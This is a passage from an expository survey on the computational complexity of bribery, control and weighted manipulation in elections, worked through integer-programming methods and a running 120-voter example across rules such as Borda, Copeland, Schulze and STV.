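This approach covers every scoring rule, including plurality, veto, k-approval and Borda. The condition "p has at least as many points as c" is a linear inequality, and the program needs only m − 1 of them, one for each rival of p.

Faliszewski and colleagues say that it isn't clear whether Copeland's and Kemeny's rules qualify. With co-winners as the goal, a small example settles the question. If two elections satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does their average. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, and many rules always elect such a candidate alone. Consider these two elections and their average:

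| Ranking | First election | Second election | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, p | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| b, p, a | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| p, a, b | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| p, b, a | 0 | 6 | 3 |

In the first election the candidates are in symmetrical positions, so any rule that treats candidates alike makes all three co-winners. In the second, p beats b by 6 to 4 and a by 10 to 0. So p wins both elections. But in the average, b beats both a and p by 8 to 6 and is the only winner. A single set of inequalities that held for p in the first two elections would also have to hold for p in the average.

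The argument applies to Copeland, maximin, Kemeny and every other rule that treats candidates alike and, when there is a Condorcet winner, elects only that candidate. It also applies to Dodgson's rule, which Faliszewski and colleagues list as implementable. All of these rules need more than one integer program.

### One program for each way of winning

An attacker can split the ways p can win into cases that can each be described by linear inequalities, and solve one integer program per case. The attack is possible if any of the programs has a solution. This keeps the problem FPT as long as the number of cases depends only on m.

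For Copeland, a case specifies who wins each head-to-head contest, or that it is a tie. There are at most 3^(m(m−1)/2) cases, which is 27 with three candidates. In 12 of the 27, p is a co-winner. One of them is the cycle in which p beats a, a beats b and b beats p, so that every candidate has a score of 0. Its program has three inequalities:

- y₄ + y₅ + y₆ > y₁ + y₂ + y₃ (p beats a)
- y₁ + y₂ + y₅ > y₃ + y₄ + y₆ (a beats b)
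- y₁ + y₃ + y₄ > y₂ + y₅ + y₆ (b beats p)

In the 120-voter example, a and p tie head-to-head with 60 votes each, and the other two contests already have the results p needs. Bribing one voter to change their ranking from a, b, p to p, a, b is therefore enough to make p a co-winner, compared with 15 bribes under Borda.

Under maximin, each candidate's score comes from their worst head-to-head contest. The attacker guesses each candidate's opponent in that contest, and the inequalities require that these guesses are right and that p's score is at least as high as anyone else's. For Kemeny's rule, the attacker guesses the ranking with the lowest score, which must have p at the top. Every ranking's score is a sum of voter counts, so comparing the guessed ranking with all the others takes m! − 1 inequalities.

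For STV, the attacker guesses the elimination order. For p to win after b is eliminated first, b must have the fewest first places, and more voters must rank p above a than a above p. In the example, b and p have 30 first places each, so an attacker who cannot rely on the tie-break needs one bribe. Changing one voter's ranking from a, b, p to p, a, b leaves candidate a with 59 first places, b with 30 and p with 31. Then b is eliminated, and p beats a by 61 to 59.

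*Schulze's* rule is harder to split into cases. It uses the *margin* of one candidate over another, which is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A path leads from one candidate to another, possibly through others. Its strength is the smallest margin along it. A candidate wins if, for every rival, their strongest path to the rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back. In the example, a's margin over b and b's margin over p are both 60, and a and p tie. The path a → b → p therefore has strength 60, while the strongest path from p to a has strength 0, so p loses.

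Guessing the margins themselves would not work, because the number of possible margins grows with the number of voters. Hemaspaandra and colleagues guess an outline of a proof that the candidate wins. For each rival, the outline names one strong path to the rival and, on every path back, one weak link. The inequalities say that no weak link has a larger margin than any step of the strong path. The full outline also explains why the losers lose, but to make p a co-winner the part about p is enough. In the example, this outline works:

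| Rival | Strong path from p | Path back | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p → a | a → p | a → p |
| a | p → a | a → b → p | b → p |
| b | p → a → b | b → p | b → p |
| b | p → a → b | b → a → p | b → a |

Moving 15 voters from the ranking a, b, p to the ranking p, a, b satisfies all the integer program's inequalities. The margins of p over a and of b over p are then 30 each, and a's margin over b is still 60. Each bribe changes a margin by at most 2, so with only 14 bribes the path a → b → p would keep a strength of at least 32, while no path from p to a could exceed 28.

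*Ranked pairs* takes the pairs of candidates in order of margin, largest first. It fixes the order of each pair unless earlier decisions imply one, and the top candidate in the resulting ranking wins. For this rule, Hemaspaandra and colleagues guess what happens in each round. In its simplest form, the guess gives the sequence of pairs and the winner of each, and the inequalities require that the margins never increase along the sequence. The same 15 bribes put p at the top if the rule takes p's margin over a before b's equal margin over p, but otherwise the briber needs 16.

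| Rule | What the attacker guesses | Programs, 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | Bribes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Kemeny | the best ranking | 2 | 6 | 24 | 15 |
| STV | the elimination order | 2 | 6 | 24 | 1, if ties go against p |
| Maximin | each candidate's worst contest | 8 | 81 | 1,024 | 15 |
| Copeland | all head-to-head results | 27 | 729 | 59,049 | 1 |
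| Ranked pairs | the order and winners of the pairs | 48 | 46,080 | 3.7 billion | 15, if ties favour p |
| Schulze | strong paths and weak links for p | 16 | 5,832,000 | 2 × 10^34 | 15 |

The program counts are upper limits, since many guesses contradict themselves or elect someone else.

Yang handles most of these rules with one construction based on *generalized scoring rules*, a class that Xia and Conitzer defined. Such a rule turns each ballot into a list of r numbers, adds up the lists, and chooses the winner based only on which totals are larger, smaller or equal. The totals can compare in at most 3^(r(r−1)/2) patterns, and the attacker solves a program for each pattern in which p wins. The construction also covers all 22 standard types of control, including those that partition the voters.

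That generality greatly increases the number of cases. For STV, the list can contain every candidate's first-place count within every possible set of remaining candidates. With three candidates it has 12 entries, which allows up to 3^66 patterns, or about 3 × 10^31, whereas guessing the elimination order takes two programs.

### Voter control under approval voting

An approval ballot is a set of candidates, so with m candidates there are 2^m vote types, instead of the m! types for rankings. Under approval voting, making a chosen candidate p win by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard when there are many candidates, but an integer program with one unknown per vote type solves it when there are few.

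Suppose the attacker may add up to k voters from a pool. Adding a voter who doesn't approve of p never helps, so only the 2^(m−1) voter types that approve of p matter. Each added voter who approves of p but not a rival c reduces c's lead over p by 1, while a voter who approves of both leaves it unchanged. So for each rival c that leads p by d approvals, the attacker must add at least d voters who approve of p but not c.

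This is the *set multicover* problem, in which one has to choose at most k sets so that each element belongs to a required number of them. The elements are p's rivals, and each voter in the pool contributes the set of rivals they reject. Bredereck and colleagues give its program. For each set A, the unknown x_A is the number of chosen voters who reject exactly the rivals in A, and b_A is the number of such voters in the pool:

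- x_A ≤ b_A for each A
- the sum of all x_A is at most k
- for each rival c, the x_A whose set A contains c add up to at least c's lead over p

Suppose that a leads p by 3 approvals and b leads p by 2. The pool has one voter who approves of p alone, four who approve of p and a, and four who approve of p and b. The two leads add up to 5, and only one voter can reduce both, so three added voters can reduce the total by at most 4. Adding four voters can eliminate both leads if we choose the one who approves of p alone, two who approve of p and b, and one who approves of p and a.

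The same program handles deletion. The attacker deletes voters who don't approve of p, and each deletion reduces the lead of every rival the deleted voter approves of.

With ten candidates, this program has 512 unknowns, while the program for bribery with rankings has about 1.3 × 10^13. Bribery under approval voting needs one unknown for each pair of types, 4^m in total. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unlimited, although manipulation under approval voting is easy.

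### Dodgson and Young scores

Integer programs were used to find election winners before they were used to plan bribery. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick applied Lenstra's theorem to Charles Dodgson's voting rule. A candidate's *Dodgson score* is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots that would make that candidate a Condorcet winner, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. Computing these scores is NP-hard in general.

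With few candidates, an integer program can compute p's score. Its variable z_is is the number of voters of type i on whose ballots p moves up s places. For each type i, these numbers must add up to nᵢ, and for each rival, more than half the voters must end up ranking p higher. The program minimizes the total number of swaps, which is the sum of all s · z_is.

In the 120-voter example, p needs 31 more voters to beat b and one more to beat a. A swap moves p past one candidate on one ballot, so p's score is at least 32. Moving p up two places on one ballot ranked a, b, p and one place on 30 others takes exactly 32 swaps, so p's score is 32. Candidate a scores 1 and b scores 31, so a wins.

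Under *Young's rule*, a candidate's score is the smallest number of voters whose removal would make them a Condorcet winner. The program has one unknown per ranking, the number of voters with that ranking to remove. In the example, a's score is again 1, while b and p both score 61. For p, the solution removes all 60 voters who rank a, b, p and one who ranks b, p, a. Then p beats b by 30 to 29 and a by 59 to 0.

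These programs find the winner, but they don't fully solve bribery under the same rules. A larger program can choose bribes and swaps together to determine whether k bribes can bring p's Dodgson score down to some number t. But p wins only if no rival has a lower score. That condition covers every possible set of swaps for each rival, and adding unknowns to a program can only express that some suitable set exists.

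### More voters and more candidates

In all these programs, the number of voters of each type appears only as a constant. With the example scaled up to 120 million voters, the bribery program still has 36 unknowns, and only its constants get longer. The answer is 15 million bribes. Enumeration would have to consider about 2 × 10^38 combinations of vote totals. Lenstra's algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of digits, so it remains polynomial when votes are listed compactly, as a count for each type, as Faliszewski and colleagues point out.

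Adding candidates is much more costly. The last column applies the bound q^(2.5q), without its lower-order terms:

| Candidates | Rankings | Unknowns in the bribery program | Bound on the growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 10^140 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 | 10^3,975 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 | about 10^149,700 |

The running time is double-exponential in m because the number of unknowns, (m!)², appears in the exponent. Newer algorithms have better running-time bounds, but these are still double-exponential in m. For m = 3, there are q = 36 unknowns, and Augustino and Chakrabarti's factor (log 2q)^(2q) is about 10^45 with natural logarithms, not counting the additional factor 2^O(q).

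Unpriced bribery can also be modeled with fewer unknowns. The number of bribes depends only on how many voters each ranking loses, so the program needs just the new total and the loss for each ranking. That makes 12, 48 and 240 unknowns for three, four and five candidates, but the running-time bound still has m! in the exponent.

For practical use, Faliszewski and colleagues advise an attacker to design an algorithm for the specific problem. They read their result mainly as showing that nobody can prove these attacks W[1]-hard in the number of candidates, unless W[1]-hard problems are FPT. Yang supports the assumption of few candidates with a library of real preference data, in which 5 of 14 collections have fewer than ten. But with nine candidates, the bribery program has about 130 billion unknowns.

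The bounds describe the worst case, and commercial solvers often handle programs with thousands of unknowns. With three candidates, the bribery program has 36 unknowns but only nine constraints besides the requirement that each unknown be at least 0. Six are for the rankings, one is for the number of bribes and two are for p's victory. *Integer Programming with Polyhedral Constraints on the Image* (Dhar, Randolph and Węgrzycki, 2026) describes two classical cases in which integer programs become tractable: few unknowns, and few constraints with small coefficients. Faster programs for bribery use this kind of structure.

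Knowing that x₁₆ = 15 is no longer enough to calculate the cost of the briber's plan if voters have individual prices, or even to determine who wins if they have different weights.

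## Voters who differ in price

When voters have individual prices, grouping them by ranking is no longer enough. Suppose that in the 120-voter Borda election, 60 voters rank a, b, p. Ten of them charge 1 to change their vote, twenty charge 3 and thirty charge 5. The other 60 voters in the election charge 100 each. The plan from the previous section moves 15 voters from a, b, p to p, b, a, which costs between 25 and 75 depending on which 15 are chosen.

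The plan with the fewest bribes may not be the cheapest. If the 60 voters who rank a, b, p wanted 100 each and everyone else wanted 1, those 15 bribes would cost 1,500. The briber could instead pay the other 60 voters to rank p, b, a. Each of these bribes gains p only one point on a, but all 60 together cost just 60 and leave the three candidates tied at 120 points.

One way to restore the grouping is to treat voters with the same ranking but different prices as separate types. In the example, this turns three types into five. But if every voter has a different price, there are as many types as voters, so the number of unknowns grows with the electorate and Lenstra's theorem no longer helps.

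Prices are easier to handle with enumeration. Each combination of vote totals determines how many voters of each type the briber must buy, and the briber picks the cheapest of each type. Prices don't change the number of combinations, so priced bribery is in XP. Bredereck and colleagues point out that *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* had in effect proved this in 2006 for approval voting and scoring rules. For nearly ten years, nobody knew whether the problem was FPT or W[1]-hard. The same was true of priced voter control, in which the attacker pays individual voters to turn out or stay home.

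These payments can be campaign spending rather than bribes, since some voters cost more to persuade than others. Researchers use the same models to detect fraud and to analyse how well a candidate performed.

### Buying the cheapest voters first

Bredereck and colleagues settled the question with a method based on how the cost grows within one type. A briber who wants x voters of the same type should buy the x cheapest. For the voters who rank a, b, p, the cost f(x) is:

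- x, for up to 10 voters
- 3x − 20, for 10 to 30 voters
- 5x − 80, for 30 to 60 voters

Each additional voter costs at least as much as the one before, so the graph of f never becomes less steep. A function with this property is *convex*.

The smaller version of the bribery program has two unknowns per ranking, the new number of voters and the number lost. Let ℓᵢ be the number of voters that ranking i loses, and fᵢ the cost function for that ranking. The briber can afford a plan if f₁(ℓ₁) + … + f₆(ℓ₆) is at most the budget. This condition isn't linear, because the graph of f₁ has bends at 10 and 30 voters. But a few more unknowns can replace f₁(ℓ₁) with linear inequalities:

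- z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≥ ℓ₁ − 10
- z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ ℓ₁ − 30
- w ≥ ℓ₁ + 2z₁ + 2z₂

Here z₁ is the number of voters bought beyond the ten cheapest, each of whom costs 2 more than those ten. The variable z₂ is the number bought beyond the 30 cheapest, each of whom costs another 2. The budget constraint uses w in place of f₁(ℓ₁). For ℓ₁ = 15, the smallest possible values are z₁ = 5, z₂ = 0 and w = 25. For ℓ₁ = 40, they are z₁ = 30, z₂ = 10 and w = 120, which is the correct price for ten voters at 1, twenty at 3 and ten at 5.

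The inequalities also allow larger values of z₁, z₂ and w, but these only overstate the cost, so if any solution fits the budget, the one with the exact cost does too. This argument fails without convexity. If the first ten voters cost 3 each and every further voter cost 1, the last inequality would become w ≥ 3ℓ₁ − 2z₁, and a large enough z₁ would make any plan appear free.

The new unknowns don't have to be whole numbers, so this is a *mixed integer program*, one with both whole-number and real-valued unknowns. Lenstra's theorem covers these too, and only the whole-number unknowns count towards the exponent. If all 60 voters who rank a, b, p named different prices, the program would need about 60 real-valued unknowns for them, but with three candidates it would still have only 12 whole-number unknowns. Priced bribery is therefore FPT in the number of candidates.

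In the example, the smallest sufficient budget is 25, which buys ten voters at price 1 and five at price 3. This is the minimum because p needs at least 15 bribes and these are the 15 cheapest voters. An outright win for p takes 16 bribes and costs 28. If the briber only wants to defeat a, 11 bribes costing a total of 13 can make b the winner.

The method works for every rule that a single set of linear inequalities describes, including all scoring rules. For Copeland, STV and other rules that need several programs, the attacker can add the same budget constraint to each program. Voter control works the same way. If the voters in the example charge these prices for staying home, deleting 30 of those who rank a, b, p makes p a co-winner for 10 · 1 + 20 · 3 = 70.

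Prices also change the best plan for adding voters under approval voting. In the previous section's example, a led p by 3 approvals and b led p by 2. The smallest successful plan added four voters, including the one voter who approved only of p. If that voter costs 10 and everyone else in the pool costs 1, this plan costs 13. Adding five voters instead, three who approve of p and b and two who approve of p and a, costs 5.

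For priced bribery under approval voting, Bredereck and colleagues also reduce the number of integer variables from 4^m to about 2^m. The briber loses nothing by having each bribed voter approve only p, so the program has to track only the voter's old ballot. But p's final score still depends on how many of the bribed voters already approved of p. The algorithm therefore tries every possible number of new approvals for p and solves one integer program for each. Fixing this number also fixes p's final score, and therefore how many approvals each rival has to lose.

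More general theorems about integer programs with convex constraints already existed, but Bredereck and colleagues prefer their own technique because it is elementary and produces a program that ordinary commercial solvers accept. In preliminary experiments with such a solver, they found signs that the technique can be very efficient in practice.

### A price for every swap

So far, a bribed voter has charged the same amount for any new ranking. In *swap bribery*, a model that Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko introduced, each voter sets a price for every pair of candidates, and the briber pays that price to swap the two when they are next to each other on the ballot. A new ranking costs the sum of the prices of all pairs whose order has changed. Turning a, b, p into p, b, a reverses all three pairs, while turning it into p, a, b reverses only the two that involve p.

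If every swap costs 1, the plan with 15 bribes costs 45. Changing 20 ballots from a, b, p to p, a, b costs only 40 and leaves a and p tied at 130 points each. At least 40 swaps are needed, because p has to make up 60 points on a and can gain at most 1.5 points per swap on average. Swapping p with a closes the gap by two points, but b is between them on each of these ballots, so another swap has to come first, and that swap closes it by only one point.

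The 40-swap plan only moves p upwards. *Shift bribery* is the version of the problem that allows only such moves. It can represent a campaign that tries to improve voters' opinion of its own candidate.

If all voters charge the same for every swap, voters with the same ranking are again interchangeable, and Dorn and Schlotter had already given an FPT algorithm for that case. With individual prices, "cheapest first" may no longer have a clear meaning. Suppose Alice and Bob both rank a, b, p. Alice charges 1 to move p up one place and 2 to move p up two places, while Bob charges 5 and 9. A campaign wants to move p up one place on one of these ballots and two places on the other. A program with a separate cheapest-first function for each distance would use Alice's price in both, for a total of 3, even though she has only one ballot. The true minimum is 7, which comes from moving p up two places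 on Alice's ballot and one on Bob's.

Bredereck and colleagues prove that shift bribery under Borda, maximin and Copeland is FPT if all voters with the same ranking can be ordered so that nobody charges more than the next voter for any distance. Alice and Bob can be ordered this way because Alice is cheaper for both distances. The result wouldn't cover them if Alice were cheaper for a shift of one place and Bob for a shift of two.

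A mixed integer program can handle individual swap prices, although Bredereck and colleagues write that Lenstra's algorithm seems insufficient for swap bribery in general. For every voter and every ranking, the program has a real-valued unknown between 0 and 1, which is the share of the voter's ballot that goes to that ranking. Only the total for each ranking has to be a whole number. A solution may split a ballot between several rankings, but once the totals are whole numbers, assigning the ballots is a classical transportation problem, in which each voter supplies one ballot and each ranking receives a given number of them. Such a problem always has a cheapest solution that splits no ballots. The program has only m! whole-number unknowns, whatever prices the voters set, so by Lenstra's theorem swap bribery is FPT for every rule that linear inequalities can describe. The running time is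 still double-exponential in m.

### One block per voter

In 2014, *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* listed nine research challenges. One was to find direct combinatorial algorithms to replace those based on Lenstra's theorem, and another was to determine the parameterized complexity of swap bribery and shift bribery with few candidates. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, resolved the second for many common rules. They also made progress on the first, because their algorithm is single-exponential in m and does not use Lenstra's theorem.

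Their program gives every voter a separate block of unknowns:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | … | Voter n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared constraints | D | D | … | D |
| Voter 1's constraints | A | 0 | … | 0 |
| Voter 2's constraints | 0 | A | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Voter n's constraints | 0 | 0 | … | A |

A and D are small matrices of coefficients, and a 0 means that the voter's unknowns don't appear in those constraints. Integer programs with this pattern are called *n-fold integer programs*. All the blocks use the same A and D, but each can have its own prices and its own constants on the right-hand side of the constraints. The number of unknowns may grow with the number of voters, but the size of each block, the number of shared constraints and the coefficients in A and D have to stay small.

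Each voter's block describes the new ballot. It has one unknown for the rank of each candidate and one for each pair of candidates, which is 1 if the pair's order has changed and 0 otherwise. Further unknowns give the points that each candidate receives. For a voter who originally ranks a, b, p, three of the six possibilities are:

| New ranking | Ranks of a, b, p | Reversed pairs | Borda points for a, b, p |
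|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, p | 1, 2, 3 | none | 2, 1, 0 |
| p, a, b | 2, 3, 1 | a and p, b and p | 1, 0, 2 |
| p, b, a | 3, 2, 1 | all three | 0, 1, 2 |

The voter's own constraints require the ranks to be different whole numbers from 1 to m and link them to the other unknowns. To record whether p is above a, for example, let d be a's rank minus p's rank, and let u be an unknown that must be 0 or 1. The program then requires

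1 + d ≤ m · u ≤ m + d.

With three candidates, the ranking p, b, a gives d = 2. The condition then becomes 3 ≤ 3u ≤ 5, so u must be 1. The ranking a, b, p gives d = −2. The condition then becomes −1 ≤ 3u ≤ 1, so u must be 0.

The shared constraints add up the points from all the blocks and compare p's total with each rival's. Knop and colleagues require p to have strictly more points than each rival, but requiring only "at least as many" lets p be a co-winner. Copeland again needs one program for each possible set of head-to-head results. For maximin, the algorithm tries each possible score for p and, for each rival, each possible opponent who could keep that rival below this score. Since p's score can be any number from 0 to n, trying them all multiplies the number of programs by about n.

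Prices appear only in the total cost, which the program minimizes. There, a price of a million adds only about 20 binary digits to the input. A shared budget constraint would put the prices into D, where all voters must have the same coefficients. Large prices would then increase the running time, because the largest coefficient in A and D is the base of its exponential term. The theorem covers only scoring rules that give at most m points for a first place, such as Borda, plurality and k-approval, because larger scores would also increase this base.

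Other attacks fit into the same blocks. Besides swap prices, each voter can have a price for joining or leaving the election and a one-time fee for any change to the ballot. In ordinary priced bribery, which includes manipulation as a special case, all swaps are free and the attacker pays only the one-time fee. With every swap priced at 1, the program can also compute Dodgson scores. For Young scores, Knop and colleagues report the first faster algorithm since 1977.

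To solve the program, they use an algorithm by Hemmecke, Onn and Romanchuk that starts with any successful plan and repeatedly makes it cheaper. Suppose a plan in the 120-voter example bribes the ten voters at price 1, four at price 3 and one at price 5, for a total of 27. The briber can save 2 by leaving the voter at price 5 alone and bribing another voter at price 3. This changes only two blocks and leaves the vote totals unchanged. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2017) explain in *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications* that if a plan can be improved at all, some improvement changes only a limited number of blocks, however many voters there are. The algorithm finds this improvement by going through the blocks one at a time, storing only the combined effect of the changes so far on the shared constraints. If no such improvement exists, the plan is optimal.

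For scoring rules and for rules like Copeland that depend only on who wins each head-to-head contest, the running time is

2^(O(m⁶ log m)) · n³,

apart from a factor for the length of the prices. For maximin, the last factor is n⁴. The same n⁴ bound holds for Bucklin, a rule that counts first places, then first and second places, and so on, until some candidate has the support of more than half the voters.

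Kemeny's rule is the exception because, to show that p wins, the program has to compare a guessed ranking that puts p first with the rankings that put another candidate first, whose number grows like m!. The running time is therefore 2^(O((m!)⁶ log m)) · n³. The problem is still FPT, but the bound is double-exponential in m. Ignoring the hidden constant, the exponent of 2 is about 74,000 with three candidates and 382 million with four.

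### What the single-exponential bound gains

The next table compares the exponents of 2 in the bounds, ignoring hidden constants and factors that depend on the number of voters. For the programs based on Lenstra's theorem, the table uses the bound q^(2.5q), where q is the number of whole-number unknowns.

| Candidates | Lenstra, one unknown per pair of rankings | Lenstra, one unknown per ranking | n-fold, one block per voter |
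|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 465 | 39 | 1,155 |
| 4 | 13,200 | 275 | 8,192 |
| 5 | 497,000 | 2,070 | 36,300 |

The standard program for bribery without prices has one unknown per pair of rankings. The n-fold program has a worse bound than this one with three candidates and a better bound with four or more. But with four candidates, a hidden constant of only 2 would raise the n-fold exponent to 16,384 and make its bound the worse one. The table therefore cannot show how many candidates there must be for the n-fold algorithm to be faster.

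The comparison also depends on how one writes the integer program. The mixed program with real-valued shares of ballots also solves swap bribery, and it has only one integer variable per ranking. Its exponent is smaller than the n-fold program's for up to seven candidates, but with eight it is about 1.5 million, compared with 786,000.

The exponent in Knop and colleagues' n-fold bound is a polynomial in m, while the exponents for both Lenstra programs grow at least as fast as m!. The n-fold bound is therefore much smaller once m is large enough. With few candidates, none of these worst-case bounds predicts how long an algorithm takes in practice.

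### Fewer blocks and faster algorithms

The result on swap bribery first appeared at a conference in 2017, and Knop and colleagues found a faster method the same year. Instead of a block for each voter, it uses a block for each group of voters who share both a ranking and a set of prices. The example has five such groups:

| Ranking | Price | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, p | 1 | 10 |
| a, b, p | 3 | 20 |
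| a, b, p | 5 | 30 |
| b, p, a | 100 | 30 |
| p, a, b | 100 | 30 |

Each block has six unknowns, one for each ranking its voters might end up with, and these must add up to the size of the group. This is nearly the same as the original bribery program with each ranking's voters split by price. Splitting them added unknowns, which was a problem for Lenstra's algorithm, but the new algorithm can handle any number of blocks as long as they share few constraints. Under Borda with three candidates, the blocks share only two constraints, one for each of p's rivals.

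The simple form of the blocks also makes the search for improvements faster. Each block has only one constraint of its own, and the smallest change that respects it moves one voter from one ranking to another. For T groups, Knop and colleagues obtain a running time for scoring rules of

m^(O(m²)) · T³ · (log n + log s),

where s is the highest price of a swap. For Copeland and similar rules, the first factor is m^(O(m⁴)), because every pair of candidates adds a shared constraint. Ignoring the hidden constant again, the exponent of 2 for scoring rules is about 14 with three candidates, 32 with four and 58 with five. A hidden constant of 10 would raise these figures to about 143, 320 and 580. With three or four candidates, that would be worse than the 39 and 275 of the mixed program.

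The method with one block per voter takes time proportional to n³, so it is too slow when a compact vote list represents very many voters. With one block per group, n affects the running time only through its number of digits. If the example grew to 120 million voters with the same mix of rankings and prices, it would still have five blocks. The algorithm can also change many ballots in one step, so it doesn't have to replace a million expensive voters one by one. Grouping loses its advantage if every voter has different prices, because T then equals n.

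The same paper gives a faster algorithm for priced voter control under approval voting. Bredereck and colleagues had applied Lenstra's theorem to that problem, which gave a time bound double-exponential in m. The block program takes time m^(O(m²)) multiplied by the number of digits in the number of voters and in the highest price.

Later work made general n-fold programs faster as well. The 2020 journal version of *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* credits Eisenbrand and colleagues with the best algorithms at that time, and mentions early experiments suggesting that algorithms based on repeated improvement could be useful in practice. Briański, Lassota and colleagues (2025), in *On Integer Programs That Look Like Paths*, give a running time for n-fold programs of

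f(k, Δ) · L^(1+o(1)),

where L is the length of the input, Δ is the largest coefficient, and k limits both the number of shared constraints and the number of constraints in each block. For fixed k and Δ, the time grows only slightly faster than the input, instead of with the cube of the number of blocks.

These algorithms depend on the block structure. Briański and colleagues study programs in which each unknown appears in at most two constraints, which must be next to each other in the list, so the constraints form a chain rather than separate blocks joined by a few shared constraints. Solving such programs is NP-hard even if no coefficient is larger than 8. This difficulty does not arise in bribery because changing one voter's ballot affects the rest of the program only through the vote totals.

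It is less clear how much further the dependence on m can improve. Swap bribery is NP-hard under many rules when the number of candidates is unlimited, so for those rules the running time cannot be polynomial in both m and n unless P = NP. This does not rule out a dependence on m much smaller than m^(O(m²)). In 2018, Knop and colleagues listed proving matching lower bounds as an open problem. They suggested basing the proofs on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in its number of variables.

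## Weighted voters: how many candidates make manipulation hard

Weights hinder an attacker more than prices do. When coalition members hold blocks of votes that differ in size and cannot be split, deciding how they should vote can be NP-complete with only three candidates, even if they know how everyone else votes.

Voters with different weights are not interchangeable, so the number of plans to enumerate grows exponentially with the size of the coalition. Integer programming does not avoid this growth, because it needs an unknown for every combination of a ranking and a weight. If every member has a different weight, the number of unknowns grows with the coalition, and the bound from Lenstra's theorem also grows exponentially. With three candidates, a coalition of 200 such members needs 1,200 unknowns.

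The methods for priced voters don't help either. Prices affect only the cost of a plan, whereas weights limit which vote totals are possible. Three manipulators with weights 6, 6 and 24 can give a ranking a total weight of 12 or 24, but not 18. In an n-fold program, the weights would become coefficients in the shared constraints, where large coefficients make the algorithm slow.

### Partition as a Borda election

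Conitzer and colleagues proved that these obstacles come from the problem itself, not just from particular algorithms. Their proof turns any list of integers from the Partition problem into a three-candidate election that a coalition can manipulate exactly when the list splits into two parts with equal sums.

Take the integers 1, 2, 3 and the Borda rule. Doubling Borda's scores to (4, 2, 0) changes no winner and makes the arithmetic easier. The election has these voters:

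- 17 voters who rank a, b, p
- 17 voters who rank b, a, p
- three manipulators with weights 6, 12 and 18, six times the integers on the list

Before the manipulators vote, a and b have 17 · 4 + 17 · 2 = 102 points each, and p has none. Ranking p first never hurts p, so we can assume all the manipulators do it. Their total weight is 36, which gives p 36 · 4 = 144 points.

The manipulators only have to decide who comes second on each ballot. Second place earns 2 points per unit of weight, and a rival can gain at most 42 points without overtaking p, so the ballots that rank a given rival second can have a total weight of at most 21. Since all the weights are multiples of 6, the limit is actually 18. The manipulators' weights add up to 36, so each of the two rivals must be second on ballots with a total weight of exactly 18. The manipulators with weights 6 and 12 can rank p, a, b while the one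 with weight 18 ranks p, b, a.

The integers 1, 1, 4 also add up to 6, but they have no even split:

| Integers | Manipulators' weights | Most even split | p | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6, 12, 18 | 18 and 18 | 144 | 138 | 138 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 6, 6, 24 | 12 and 24 | 144 | 126 | 150 |

However the second coalition votes, one of the rivals gets at least 150 points.

For integers that add up to 2K, the construction uses 6K − 1 voters for each of the first two rankings and multiplies every integer by 6. A fast algorithm for weighted manipulation under Borda would therefore also solve Partition. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed set of ballots by counting the points. The result holds whether or not p has to win outright, because p never ties with a rival in these elections.

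The proof needs a single voter of weight 6K − 1 in place of 6K − 1 separate voters. If K has thirty digits, nobody can write down that many voters, so the translation would not take polynomial time. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005), in *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, pointed out that the earlier conference papers on which Conitzer and colleagues' article is based made the mistake of using separate voters.

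### All scoring rules except plurality

The same argument works for every three-candidate scoring rule that gives different scores for second and third place. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra extended it to any fixed number of candidates. For a scoring rule (α₁, α₂, …, αₘ), weighted manipulation is

- solvable in polynomial time if α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ
- NP-complete otherwise.

This holds whether p has to win outright or only has to be a co-winner.

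The easy case covers plurality, rules equivalent to it, and the trivial rules that give every candidate the same score. For example, (3, 2, 2, 2) elects the same candidates as (1, 0, 0, 0), because subtracting 2 from every score changes no comparison. Under plurality, the manipulators only have to put p first, because all the other places are worth the same. Under any rule in the hard case, they also have to decide which rivals receive the higher of the remaining scores. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call this property "diversity of dislike".

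With more than three candidates, some places on the ballot may give points that aren't needed in the Partition argument. The proof fills these places with extra candidates and adds heavy voters who keep the extra candidates far behind p. These voters rotate the important candidates through the top places so that each gains the same number of points.

### Where other rules become hard

With two candidates, the manipulators vote for p under any reasonable rule. Conitzer and colleagues determined how many candidates make manipulation hard under each of nine rules. Two of these rules are knockout tournaments. In a *regular cup*, the voters know the schedule of head-to-head contests before they vote. In a *randomized cup*, the organizers draw the schedule at random after the vote, and the manipulators want p's chance of winning to exceed a given probability.

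| Rule | 2 candidates | 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Veto | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| STV | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland, sole winner | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
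| Maximin | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Randomized cup | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Regular cup | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Plurality | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

Each hardness proof forces the coalition to divide its weight evenly, but the reason differs from rule to rule.

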